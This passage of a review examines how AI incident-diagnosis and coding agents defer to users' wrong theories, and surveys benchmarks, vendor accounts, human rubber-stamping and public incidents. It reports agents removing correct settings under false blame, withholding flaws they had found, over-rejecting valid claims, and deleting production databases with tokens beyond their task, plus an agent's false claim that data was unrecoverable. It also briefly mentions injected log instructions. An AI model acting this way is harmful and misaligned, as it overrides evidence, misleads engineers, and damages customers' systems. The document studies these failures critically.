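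When the researchers ordered the agents always to follow the misleading suggestion on the software-repair tasks, the agents still solved 50% to 61% of the tasks, because they could run tests and correct themselves. An agent that only diagnoses an outage can look for evidence that the release did not cause it, but it has no test that passes when it names the right cause.

Agents sometimes noticed the flaw in a user's suggestion but left it out of their reply. In a benchmark of customer-service conversations, agents identified the flaw while reasoning in 92% of runs on average. When given the standard wrong suggestions, the three Gemini models did not mention the flaw to the customer in 23% to 34% of the runs where they had identified it. If an agent did the same while diagnosing a live system, an on-call engineer who read only its summary would not learn that it had found a problem with her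 theory.

A suggestion can also influence an agent that never accepts it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave coding agents a misleading explanation of a bug. Some agents adopted the explanation and applied a useless fix, while others rejected the explanation after checking the code. A third group did not repeat the explanation but still focused on the function it named.

### Blame for settings that were correct

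Engineers sometimes suggest that the agent's own earlier work caused a problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes 365 simulated tasks in which that accusation is always false. In one, a website uses an approved security certificate, and an infrastructure leader blames the certificate setting for a mismatch and asks the agent to resolve it. The files and change history support the setting, but the facts needed to settle the question are on the certificate provider's dashboard, which the agent can't open. It should therefore leave the setting alone and ask someone to check the dashboard. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that there was no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but it removed the setting anyway and took the service offline. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked for someone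 to check with the provider.

Across the 14 models, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%. Software measured the damage by replaying later events, such as 60 connections to the website, so these figures do not depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then acted on it. Stronger models did less damage, but a larger share of it came after they had cited the evidence against making a change. Claude Opus 5 had cited such evidence in 59% of its damaging runs, so requiring an agent to print its evidence would not have prevented those runs.

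An accusation from someone in authority did more harm than any other kind of pressure. A senior person's claim deserves more weight only if senior people are right more often, and an infrastructure leader who hasn't looked at the provider's dashboard knows no more about the mismatch than the agent does.

Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo or delete any verified work without first presenting new evidence that others could check. With this instruction, the share of damaging runs fell from 42% to 13% for two of the models. Software that blocked risky commands at suspicious moments brought it down to 11%. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent could get a perfect score by never changing anything. The results therefore do not show how often the instruction would stop an agent from undoing a release that really was broken.

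### The user's explanation as one candidate among several

Marozzo and Liò begin with a household water pump that often failed to start in the evening. The owner suspected the pressure switch. ChatGPT and a plumber both agreed, and ChatGPT guided him through replacing it. The pump worked for a few days and then failed again. ChatGPT identified the cause, a worn capacitor (a part that helps start the motor), only after the owner described the restarts in more detail.

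Researchers took 30 solved technical problems and added a plausible but wrong explanation from the user to each. Gemini challenged the explanation without being asked in one case and ChatGPT in two. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the symptoms supported the explanation, Gemini objected in 28 cases and ChatGPT in 27.

The jump suggests that the models had the knowledge to object but did not use it until someone asked them to check. It may also overstate their ability to recognize a wrong explanation, because all 30 explanations were wrong and a model that objects whenever it is asked to check would have scored 30 out of 30. Asking the same question about 30 correct explanations would show whether the models were judging the evidence or responding to the doubt in the question.

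Marozzo and Liò's remedy is an agent that lists the user's explanation alongside its rivals and makes it compete with them. It works as follows:

1. The agent rates how vague the problem description is and asks up to five questions to fill obvious gaps.
2. It lists four possible causes and gives each a probability.
3. It asks questions chosen to separate the leading causes, between five and ten of them depending on how vague the description was.
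4. After each answer, it revises the probabilities. It stops when one cause reaches 90% or the questions run out.

Ordinary software around the model keeps the list of causes, rejects repeated questions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the pump case, the pressure switch starts at 45% because the owner suggested it, and the capacitor starts at 15%. By the end, the capacitor is at 90% and the switch is at 5%. The model estimates these probabilities instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule, so a sycophantic model could still give too high a probability to the cause the user suggested.

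The researchers tested the agent on 303 solved forum threads about electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults. A language model that knew the solution played the user and answered questions using only information from the thread. Another model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the confirmed cause.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33 | 35 |
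| Answer after more reasoning | 42 | 44 |
| Investigating agent, final answer | 66 | 64 |
| Investigating agent, best of its candidates | 71 | 70 |

Both baselines answered from the first description alone, while the investigating agent could ask up to 15 questions, so some of its advantage comes from having more information. Keeping a list of rival causes also seems to help. When the researchers added the parts of the method to Gemini one at a time, the list raised the score from 42 to 54, more than any later step, and the targeted questions raised it to 60.

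These threads were ordinary cases with no planted wrong explanation, and the 30-case test covered only the standard assistants. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the method improves diagnosis than that it resists a mistaken user. The claim that it resists one is based mainly on the method's design.

### A separate analyst for the reporter's theory

Volvo operates driverless trucks in mines and quarries, and the person who reports a fault sometimes includes a theory about it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early trials a single agent tended to fixate on that theory. The researchers then gave the theory to one analyst and hid it from the others. They kept it because experienced operators notice things that the logs do not show.

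A first agent rewrites the ticket, keeping what the reporter saw and removing what they think caused it. In the checkout incident, it would keep "there was a release at 13:58" and remove "the release broke checkout". Four analysts, each a separate session of the same language model, then investigate the rewritten ticket with different methods. A fifth receives the reporter's theory and must look for evidence for and against it. Software merges the hypotheses and ranks them by quality ratings from another model and by how many analysts proposed each one.

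The researchers tried this on 12 past incidents with known fixes. Six of the tickets included a suspected cause, and three of those six show what the separation can and can't do.

- **A misleading theory.** A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto it. The reporter had seen it briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the software searched for dangerous ground only below a certain speed, and the brief excess switched the search off. All three hypotheses from a single agent followed the reporter. One analyst who had never seen the theory found the real cause.
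- **A theory worth investigating.** In another case, only the analyst who had the reporter's theory produced a hypothesis that both human experts rated fully correct. Discarding the theory would have lost the answer.
- **A wrong theory that led somewhere.** A truck finished dumping its load after a restart, although a safety check had just stopped it for tilting too far. While refuting the reporter's theory, the fifth analyst discovered that the restart had reset the check. Three others found the same thing independently, and the hypothesis ranked first.

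In the ramp case, the correct answer ranked third, behind explanations with more support, because only one analyst had found it. An engineer who checked only the first hypothesis would have missed the fault. Counting votes makes sense if the analysts err independently, but these analysts ran on the same model and started from the same extracted evidence. Several of them can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence.

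The full system named the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of the 12 cases and the single agent did so in 8, a difference that could be due to chance. The full system cost about nine times as much per incident, at $8.69 compared with $0.94. The two experts disagreed about the explanations, with one accepting a top-three hypothesis in nine cases and the other in four. The ramp case is the only clear example in the set of the reporter misleading the single agent throughout.

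Agents can defer to each other as well as to people. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, an answer from a lookup tool was among the most persuasive kinds of claim. When one agent asks another to investigate, the reply usually also arrives as a tool result. A mistaken helper agent might therefore sway the main agent more than a mistaken engineer would, though the experiment did not test this directly. Agents can also obey instructions that an outsider has planted in a system's logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that how often they do so varies widely between models.

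### The opposite error: rejecting claims that are true

An agent that dismissed every suggestion would do very well in most of these experiments, because the suggestions were nearly always wrong. It would work poorly with an engineer who is right 60% of the time.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) used short written cases to measure how often five older models accepted invalid causal claims and how often they rejected valid ones. When the claims were drawn from observational data, the models rejected nearly all of the invalid ones. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also rejected 60% of the valid claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 40%, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted them all. The five models would have scored almost the same on a test with only invalid claims.

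Arguing for a flawed conclusion hardly moved most of the models, but telling them that they were probably wrong and should think again had a much larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct answers after such a challenge, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 27%. GPT-5.2 abandoned only 13%. An engineer who types "are you sure?" just as a check can lead some models to abandon a correct diagnosis.

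Chang's remedy is a second model that audits each answer without access to the correct one. It checks that the answer follows from the reasoning and, when the user pressures the agent, that the answer doesn't rest on the user's belief alone. Suppose an agent's reasoning shows that checkout requests are waiting for the database, but its report names the release as the cause because the engineer does. The auditor would reject the report and make the agent try again, even if the release turned out to be the cause.

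That rule seems to conflict with the worked example, where the engineer's word alone raises the probability that the release is the cause to 60%. The two are consistent if the hunch guides what the agent investigates and the report relies on evidence an engineer could look up. The 60% is a good reason to investigate the release first, but a report that relied on it would only repeat what the engineer had told the agent. It is unclear how well the rule works, because Chang's main results for the audit come from questions about what would have happened under other circumstances, not from the tests in which a user applied pressure. The results also do not measure the rule's effect separately from the audit's other parts. One of those parts is an instruction to ignore all user hints after a first failure, and Chang warns that too sceptical a tone can make a model reject valid claims.

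Newer models face the same trade-off. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted suggestions from the user and from a source described as reliable. Half of the suggestions were correct, and the model had initially been wrong.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

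Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored good information most of the time. Instructions that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. When the researchers disabled a small set of a model's internal weights that supported sycophancy, the model also became less able to accept valid corrections. Similarly, warning an operations agent about mistaken engineers could also make it slower to accept what the disk metric shows.

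### How little the experiments cover live operations

None of these experiments put an operations agent and an on-call engineer together on a live outage. Terminal-Bench comes closest in subject, but its tasks run in isolated test environments and have a correct solution that software can check. The truck incidents were real, but they were over before the agents saw them, and Seegers and colleagues call for tests in live investigations. None of this work measures how large the effect is in production, where the agent has to weigh a wrong hunch against incomplete telemetry and the engineer is in a hurry.

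A company could get much closer without risking an outage by repeating the with-and-without comparison on saved telemetry from its past incidents. It should also include runs in which someone suggests the true cause, to check whether the agent has started rejecting correct suggestions.

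## Reports from teams that use the agents

Several companies have published accounts of using operations agents on real incidents. Most of these accounts come from companies that sell the agent or the model it runs on. A few small outside studies examine how practising engineers treat the agents' diagnoses.

### Fast with logs, unreliable on causes

Palcuie helps keep Anthropic's Claude models online. By his talk at QCon London in March 2026, he was turning to Claude before his monitoring dashboards. But when people ask him whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, he says no, and points out that his team is still hiring. He divides incident work into observing, interpreting the observations, deciding and acting. He calls Claude superhuman at observing, but his main example of failure is in interpreting the observations.

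On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with internal server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it queried the last hour of errors and found an unhandled exception in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them. These accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 with the same email pattern, and the other 3,800 had not sent anything yet. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie says that without Claude he would have filed a bug report and not contacted the account-abuse team that night.

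His example of failure involves a cache, where a model's servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to process the whole text again for each new word of an answer. If the servers lose the cache, they must reprocess many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests then roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time, Claude concluded that traffic had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions can prevent this mistake, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". He adds that a new team member would believe the capacity explanation immediately.

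The graph was accurate, but the causal claim was unsupported. Claude makes a similar leap with recent changes. Given the time of an incident, it quickly lists the deployments that might matter, then tends to say it has found the root cause. Palcuie replies that it has found three possible causes. If a release is easy to undo, he undoes it and checks whether the errors fall. In the checkout incident, that check would mislead him for a few minutes because the restart clears the hanging requests.

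Claude also drafts incident reviews for Palcuie's team. Palcuie finds the drafts readable and about 80% complete, but thinks Claude settles on one root cause too quickly. It lacks information about, for example, why nobody tested the backup database. Palcuie has seen false accounts spread through the company from unreviewed drafts. Claude now marks uncertain passages, and people must resolve every mark before a review becomes official.

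The models have improved since that talk. A newer account, Anthropic's *Claude on call*, comes from the team that runs the automated tests on the company's code. Half of Claude's first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the quickest name the cause in four minutes or less. In one incident, 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. The team acknowledges that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time", but doesn't report how often it is wrong. The 14-minute figure therefore measures how soon engineers get an analysis, whether or not it is correct.

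### Amazon's Kiro agent

Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* describes how the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also uses it to investigate alarms. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling partway through. A program that watches the ticket queue started a Kiro session, which measured the problem, classified it and tested competing explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the ticket had a diagnosis with supporting evidence and a recommended next step, so the on-call engineer only had to read it and decide what to do.

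Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis. But the agent still blamed "either a production bug or capacity scaling", which are quite different causes, and he doesn't say which was right. The agent was useful because it quickly produced a short list at an hour when no person would have started investigating, but the case doesn't show that it found the root cause.

An incident from the week before is better evidence of careful diagnosis, because the agent tested the kind of capacity explanation that Claude had accepted in Palcuie's cache incidents. An alarm on another model seemed to show a capacity shortage across all its servers. The agent matched every error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. This pointed to uneven quotas between the groups and led to the discovery of a hidden bug in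 another system.

The system consists mostly of written instructions and connections to ordinary tools. It has 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. Only their index is loaded into a session, and the agent opens the playbook that fits, because loading them all would fill the model's context with irrelevant instructions. The strongest available model leads the investigation, and cheaper models do the subtasks. On unclear questions, the agent consults models from three providers and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. Agreement is less informative because the models may share a mistake, as the analysts did in the truck study.

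The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls. This limits the damage it can do directly, but it can still send an engineer after the wrong cause. The team's most effective rule addresses that risk by requiring the agent to test and rule out competing hypotheses before it states a conclusion. Somarouthu says the rule helped more than any model upgrade. Automated checks of arithmetic, alarm status and duplicate tickets then removed other errors that people had been catching by hand.

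The agent completes about 250 investigations in a typical month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. Somarouthu gives no error rate, but he mentions hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs. That ratio could be higher or lower than the share of wrong diagnoses, because some errors may have gone unnoticed and some corrections concerned behaviour, such as asking for permission too often.

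### Stored lessons that were never true

When Kiro's engineers correct the agent, the system adds the correction to a store that the agent reads in every later session. For a time, the system saved whatever text was pending when a session ended, so interrupted sessions added raw ticket comments to the store as lessons. In later sessions, the agent treated those comments as established operational knowledge.

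In the checkout incident, the engineer might comment on the ticket, "Looks like the release again." If the session then broke off, her guess would be stored as a lesson. At the next checkout alarm, the agent would begin by suspecting a release even if nobody suggested one. To reveal the problem, an investigator would have to empty the store as well as rerun the agent without the engineer's message, because her earlier guess would still be in the store.

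The team now checks the format of each lesson before saving it and removes bad entries every night. A format check can reject a raw comment, but it can't verify that a properly written lesson is true. An outdated line in the agent's reference documents caused similar trouble, leading to errors in several tickets before a person noticed. When a session goes wrong, the engineers now also look for the document that misled the agent and correct it.

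Anthropic's testing team has a similar file. Claude adds an entry after each incident and reads the file before the next investigation. One entry corrects an engineer who had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file before looking at the metrics. Such notes could make an agent more careful, but the benefit is unproven. Zhao and colleagues found no study in which stored experience allowed a recurring incident to be resolved with fewer resources. They recommend keeping the verified outcome and an expiry date with each stored case, because a wrong diagnosis can otherwise serve as evidence for the next one.

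### Answers that stop at a symptom

In *How we built an AI SRE agent*, Datadog engineers Shan and Ratchford describe how an early version of Bits AI SRE, an agent the company sells, failed. It investigated a program that kept crashing and reported that the program had run out of memory, which was true but only a symptom. A newer version found that unusually large messages had used up the memory. An engineer who had only the first answer might add memory and see the crashes return with the next large message.

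In another incident, a message queue fell behind because it had become slow to record its progress. One of the early agent's 12 queries identified this cause, but others returned alarming, irrelevant errors from a different service. A language model then summarised all 12 results for the agent and named the wrong cause. The newer version forms hypotheses, queries data relevant to each, and investigates further only where the evidence supports it.

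These failures match the benchmark results, and a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. The evidence for the improvement is weaker, because Shan and Ratchford chose both incidents to show the new version succeeding and don't report how often it fails.

The online retailer Zalando does publish error rates, though for a different task. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) describes language models that read thousands of the company's incident reviews to find recurring problems with its databases and storage. Early versions used small models, which hallucinated in up to 40% of cases. One reported a nonexistent failure of Amazon's DynamoDB database because the name appeared in the title of a linked document. Better instructions reduced the rate to below 15%, and a larger model made it negligible.

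Even after the change of model, the system sometimes wrongly named a technology as the cause merely because a review mentioned it prominently. This happened about 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4, despite instructions and examples meant to prevent it. In that project, invented evidence was easier to eliminate than false causal claims. An agent working from live telemetry could do better, since Sonnet 4 is now an old model, or worse, since the reviews already contained the engineers' own explanations.

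### Whether one agent can escape fixation

Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, an essay by the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, argues that even with better models, companies will sometimes need several investigators with different perspectives on an incident, whether people, agents or both. Intelligent people often fixate, or anchor, on an explanation that leads nowhere, and coding agents do the same. Hochstein expects future agents to fixate less often but never to stop entirely, and a company still has to recover when its agent is stuck. Another investigator may help just by asking how the others know that the problem isn't something else.

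When several investigators work on an incident, someone also has to keep track of which explanations the others are testing and what they have already changed. Hochstein had not found a product that did this. An agent can summarise the incident for an engineer who has just joined, but the summary soon goes out of date as the system changes.

Vendors reply that their systems already use several agents to investigate. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an outage in which one database query exhausted the connections. Separate agents examined metrics, logs and traces in parallel, testing several hypotheses at once. They identified the cause in 8 minutes, with a stated confidence of 0.91, while the engineers on call took 28. The engineers spent most of that time establishing that their own recent release was responsible. An agent fixated on the latest release would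 also have been right, so the case does not show that parallel investigation prevents fixation.

The reply accepts part of Hochstein's argument by replacing the single investigator with a group of agents. Whether agents in one product differ enough to correct each other is still disputed. If one model lists the hypotheses for the checkout incident and omits the disk, parallel agents will not examine the disk unless one of them goes beyond the list. Zhao and colleagues recommend separate agents when they have different data, tools, permissions or checking duties. In the truck incidents that Seegers and colleagues studied, hiding the reporter's theory from some analysts created a difference of this kind.

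*Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes how a team at LaunchDarkly, which sells software-development tools, uses one agent to check another. The first agent investigates an alert and writes a repair plan. The second compares the plan and its evidence with the original alert, and can approve, rewrite or reject the plan. Salem says this catches overconfident plans, but doesn't report how many it caught or how many bad plans it missed. Both agents use a model chosen for strong reasoning. If both use the same model, the second agent may repeat the first one's mistake.

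### Speed without error rates

The company accounts report speed much more often than accuracy.

| Account | Commercial interest | Speed reported | Error rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palcuie | Anthropic sells Claude | None | None |
| Anthropic, testing team | Sells Claude | Median of 14 minutes to first analysis | None |
| Somarouthu | Amazon sells Kiro | Median of 13.6 minutes per investigation | None |
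| Shan and Ratchford | Datadog sells the agent | Incidents resolved up to 95% faster | None |
| Grafana Labs | Sells the tool | 8 minutes against 28 in one incident | None |
| Salem | LaunchDarkly sells related tools | None | None |
| Kolesnikov | Zalando is a user | Analysis time cut from days to hours | About 10% false attribution |

An "up to" figure describes the best case, and the teams also chose which incidents to report. Their admissions of failure are more credible than their claims of success because they go against the company's interest. However, the teams say they have since fixed most of the failures they describe.

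A company could measure its own error rate without much expense. Suppose the Kiro team drew 50 of a month's 250 investigations at random and compared each diagnosis with the cause that engineers later established. If five were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4% to 21%. That estimate is imprecise but far more informative than a hand-picked success. Zalando did something similar, with people checking all of its system's outputs during development and a random 10% to 20% later.

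Published research has the same gap. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 12 had evidence from a deployment or a user study, and that evidence was mostly about advice or investigation. One of these systems, Nissist, can carry out repairs. Its evaluation involved 20 on-call engineers but only five incidents, and did not measure outcomes in production.

### What engineers do with a doubtful diagnosis

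*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built to investigate failed tests at Westermo, a Swedish company that makes industrial network equipment and tests it every night. The task resembles incident response because the evidence is spread across the logs of several devices, but no customers are waiting. Six practitioners rated reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes.

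The engineers found the evidence section among the most valuable parts of a report. It led them to relevant log entries even when they rejected the proposed cause. They found the confidence value hard to interpret, understandably, since nobody had checked it against the agent's accuracy. They also warned that a plausible wrong answer can keep influencing an investigation after the engineer has put the report aside. One said that if the agent calls something normal, "then you might not even think about looking there".

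The researchers compared a single agent with a group of specialised agents, all running on GPT-5.4, on two failures. Practitioners preferred the single agent's report on one failure and the group's on the other. The group took about 130 seconds per report, compared with 40 for the single agent, and cost roughly twice as much. Across 30 repeated runs per failure, the single agent also named the same cause more consistently, though this does not show that the cause was correct.

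This result doesn't settle the argument about fixation, because none of the specialised agents had the job of challenging another's explanation. They divided the work into finding the test's details, identifying the devices, reading the logs and writing the report. The study also had no independently confirmed causes, so its ratings show how convincing and useful the reports seemed, not whether they were right.

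Confidence labels caused disagreement in another study too. ARGUS is an agent that posts a diagnosis in the chat channel where engineers discuss an incident. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, tested it on ten injected faults and interviewed six on-call engineers about its reports. An earlier version had asked the model how confident it was, but the answers varied between runs of the same case. The researchers replaced this with a fixed rule based on two numbers:

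- the share of the agent's live queries that succeeded;
- how many of three kinds of background material it found, namely written procedures, similar past incidents and notes about the system.

The label is "Very High" if every query succeeds and at least two kinds of material are available. Suppose an agent investigating the checkout incident successfully queries the checkout service's status and log, and finds a written procedure and an old incident caused by a release. The label would be "Very High" even if the agent blamed the release and never queried the database, because the rule doesn't check whether the agent searched in the right place.

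Two of the six engineers found the confidence label useful, and three either ignored it under stress or thought it could do harm. One feared that showing high confidence too early would mislead the team. Several suggested letting the system lower the label when evidence is missing, but never raise it beyond what the evidence supports.

All six engineers interviewed used ARGUS's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, but doubted the fixes it recommended. One said that without the fixes, "I would fully trust it". ARGUS named the right cause in all ten tests. The doubts about its fixes had some basis, since one recommended command searched for a missing program in a registry that had never contained it. The reports the engineers saw came from these tests, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

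One engineer described a real incident that suggests they might not. ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because the system couldn't download a program. The underlying cause was that an automatic rule had deleted the program, in a part of Amazon's cloud that ARGUS couldn't access. Nothing in the report showed that the diagnosis was incomplete. Even careful graders can overlook such gaps. A practising engineer lowered several of the full marks that two graders had given to parts of the test reports.

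Both studies found that the agents helped most with unfamiliar problems. The ARGUS engineers estimated that they saved 20 to 30 minutes on a messaging system few of them knew, and two to five minutes on routine alarms. But an engineer who doesn't know a system is also less able to recognise a wrong diagnosis of it, as Palcuie observed of new team members faced with the capacity explanation.

### Approval without checking

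Many companies rely on people to approve what an agent proposes. Data from coding agents suggest that these reviewers often don't look closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the individual actions that Claude Code asks permission to take. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

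Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer on a live system. Anthropic was also using the results to promote an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. Still, the effect is large, and the decline suggests that repetition makes people less attentive.

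People seem to examine larger decisions more carefully. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the same agent presented, though some probably just preferred a different approach. A diagnosis is more like a plan than a single command, and it comes up less often, about eight times a day at Kiro's rate of 250 investigations a month. On-call engineers may check more carefully than the testers did, but no one has measured this by giving them a mix of correct and wrong diagnoses.

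The effort of checking also matters, even without fatigue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction required extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Rejecting a diagnosis during an outage takes far more work than correcting a label.

### Loss of skill

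Engineers learn to recognise a wrong diagnosis largely by making diagnoses themselves. Palcuie worries about what an engineer learns when Claude finds the fault and suggests undoing a release, and the engineer only approves it. Junior engineers would no longer practise on easy incidents, so they would be unprepared for their first difficult one.

Elizabeth (2026), in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, connects this worry with older research. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves its operators with only the rare, difficult failures and takes away the practice they need to handle them. Elizabeth also cites a study of doctors who used AI to find growths during bowel examinations. After they had worked with it for some time, their detection rate without it had fallen from 28% to 22%.

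That study makes a loss of skill plausible for on-call engineers, though their work is very different. Engineers may also learn from agents. In the ARGUS interviews, an engineer with three months at the company said a report had helped them understand an unfamiliar system and decide what to do next. Neither effect has been measured in incident response. Measuring them would require testing engineers without an agent, both before and after they had worked with one.

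Some software engineers already describe depending on language models. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most participants said they would not put AI-written code into production without reviewing it, but some said that if their language model became unavailable, they would wait for it to return before continuing to work. Palcuie's team can't wait in this way, because some of the outages it has to repair are outages of Claude.

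## Public incidents in which a false belief led to harm

In the companies' own accounts, engineers usually caught the wrong diagnosis, but in several public incidents nobody caught the mistake in time, and customers lost data or service. Most of these incidents involved coding agents with access to production, the live system that customers use, though none involved a product known to have been built for diagnosing outages. They are relevant because an operations agent with write access could run the same commands on the same kinds of system.

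An agent can cause harm by making a damaging change itself or by reporting something false that leads a person to make the change. In the checkout incident, an agent could cause harm by undoing the 13:58 release or by telling the engineer to undo it.

The table also sorts the false beliefs by origin. An invented belief never had any support, a stale one used to be true, and an assumed one is a guess that nobody checked.

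| Incident | False belief | Origin | How the harm came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleting a storage volume would affect only a test system | Assumed | Coding agent acted |
| Grigorev's website, reported March 2026 | The live system was safe to delete | Assumed, after a setup mistake | Coding agent acted |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Not public | Not public | Coding agent acted, according to press reports |
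| Replit, July 2025 | A database change was safe | Assumed | Coding agent acted |
| Replit, July 2025 | Nobody could restore the deleted data | Invented | Coding agent advised |
| Amazon's online shop, March 2026 | Advice based on an old internal page was still correct | Stale | Engineer followed an AI tool's advice |
| Meta, March 2026 | Not public | Not public | Employee followed an agent's advice |

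### PocketOS and a guess about a test system

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

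1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created that token to manage web domains.
4. It sent a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the missing data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's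 entire database*). The lasting loss was much smaller than Crane's widely read post suggested, though his customers still had a day or more of disruption.

By its own later account, the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. It could have checked this by looking up which environments used the volume. Deleting the volume was also a drastic and irreversible response to a credentials problem, and Crane reports no test beforehand that showed the volume was at fault.

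Crane was mistaken too. He didn't know that the token could delete volumes, and he thought the recent backups were gone. He wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab disputes this, listing narrower kinds of token and explaining that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. He also writes that Railway keeps separate off-site backups, but that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Crane's belief that the backups were gone was reasonable given what he could see, since Railway's own documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

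Cooper and Crane agree that the deletion request took effect at once. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that route. They still disagree about who was to blame. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, while Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway.

### Live systems mistaken for something disposable

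The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website while using Claude Code to update a new one. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a setup mistake on his new laptop, which left the automation with wrong information about what was real and what was safe to delete. The automation erased the network, the services and a database holding years of course data instead of removing duplicates. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

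In the second case, a person's mistake produced the false belief and the agent acted on it. In a third case, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

In all three cases, the mistake was about which system the agent was changing, not what was wrong with it. A correct diagnosis does not prevent this mistake. An agent could find the full disk in the checkout incident and then clear the wrong database's disk.

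Reports of destructive agents have continued since August. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes the reported loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. These reports are weaker evidence about false beliefs, because a deletion alone doesn't show that the agent held one. An agent might misjudge what the files are or misread an instruction, or a badly written command might delete more than intended.

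### The dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a service that shows them what they spend. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, cites four people who said that engineers had allowed the coding agent Kiro to make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Somarouthu's team uses the same agent to investigate alarms.

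Amazon confirmed the interruption to Reuters but rejects the explanation. Its published reply attributes the event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

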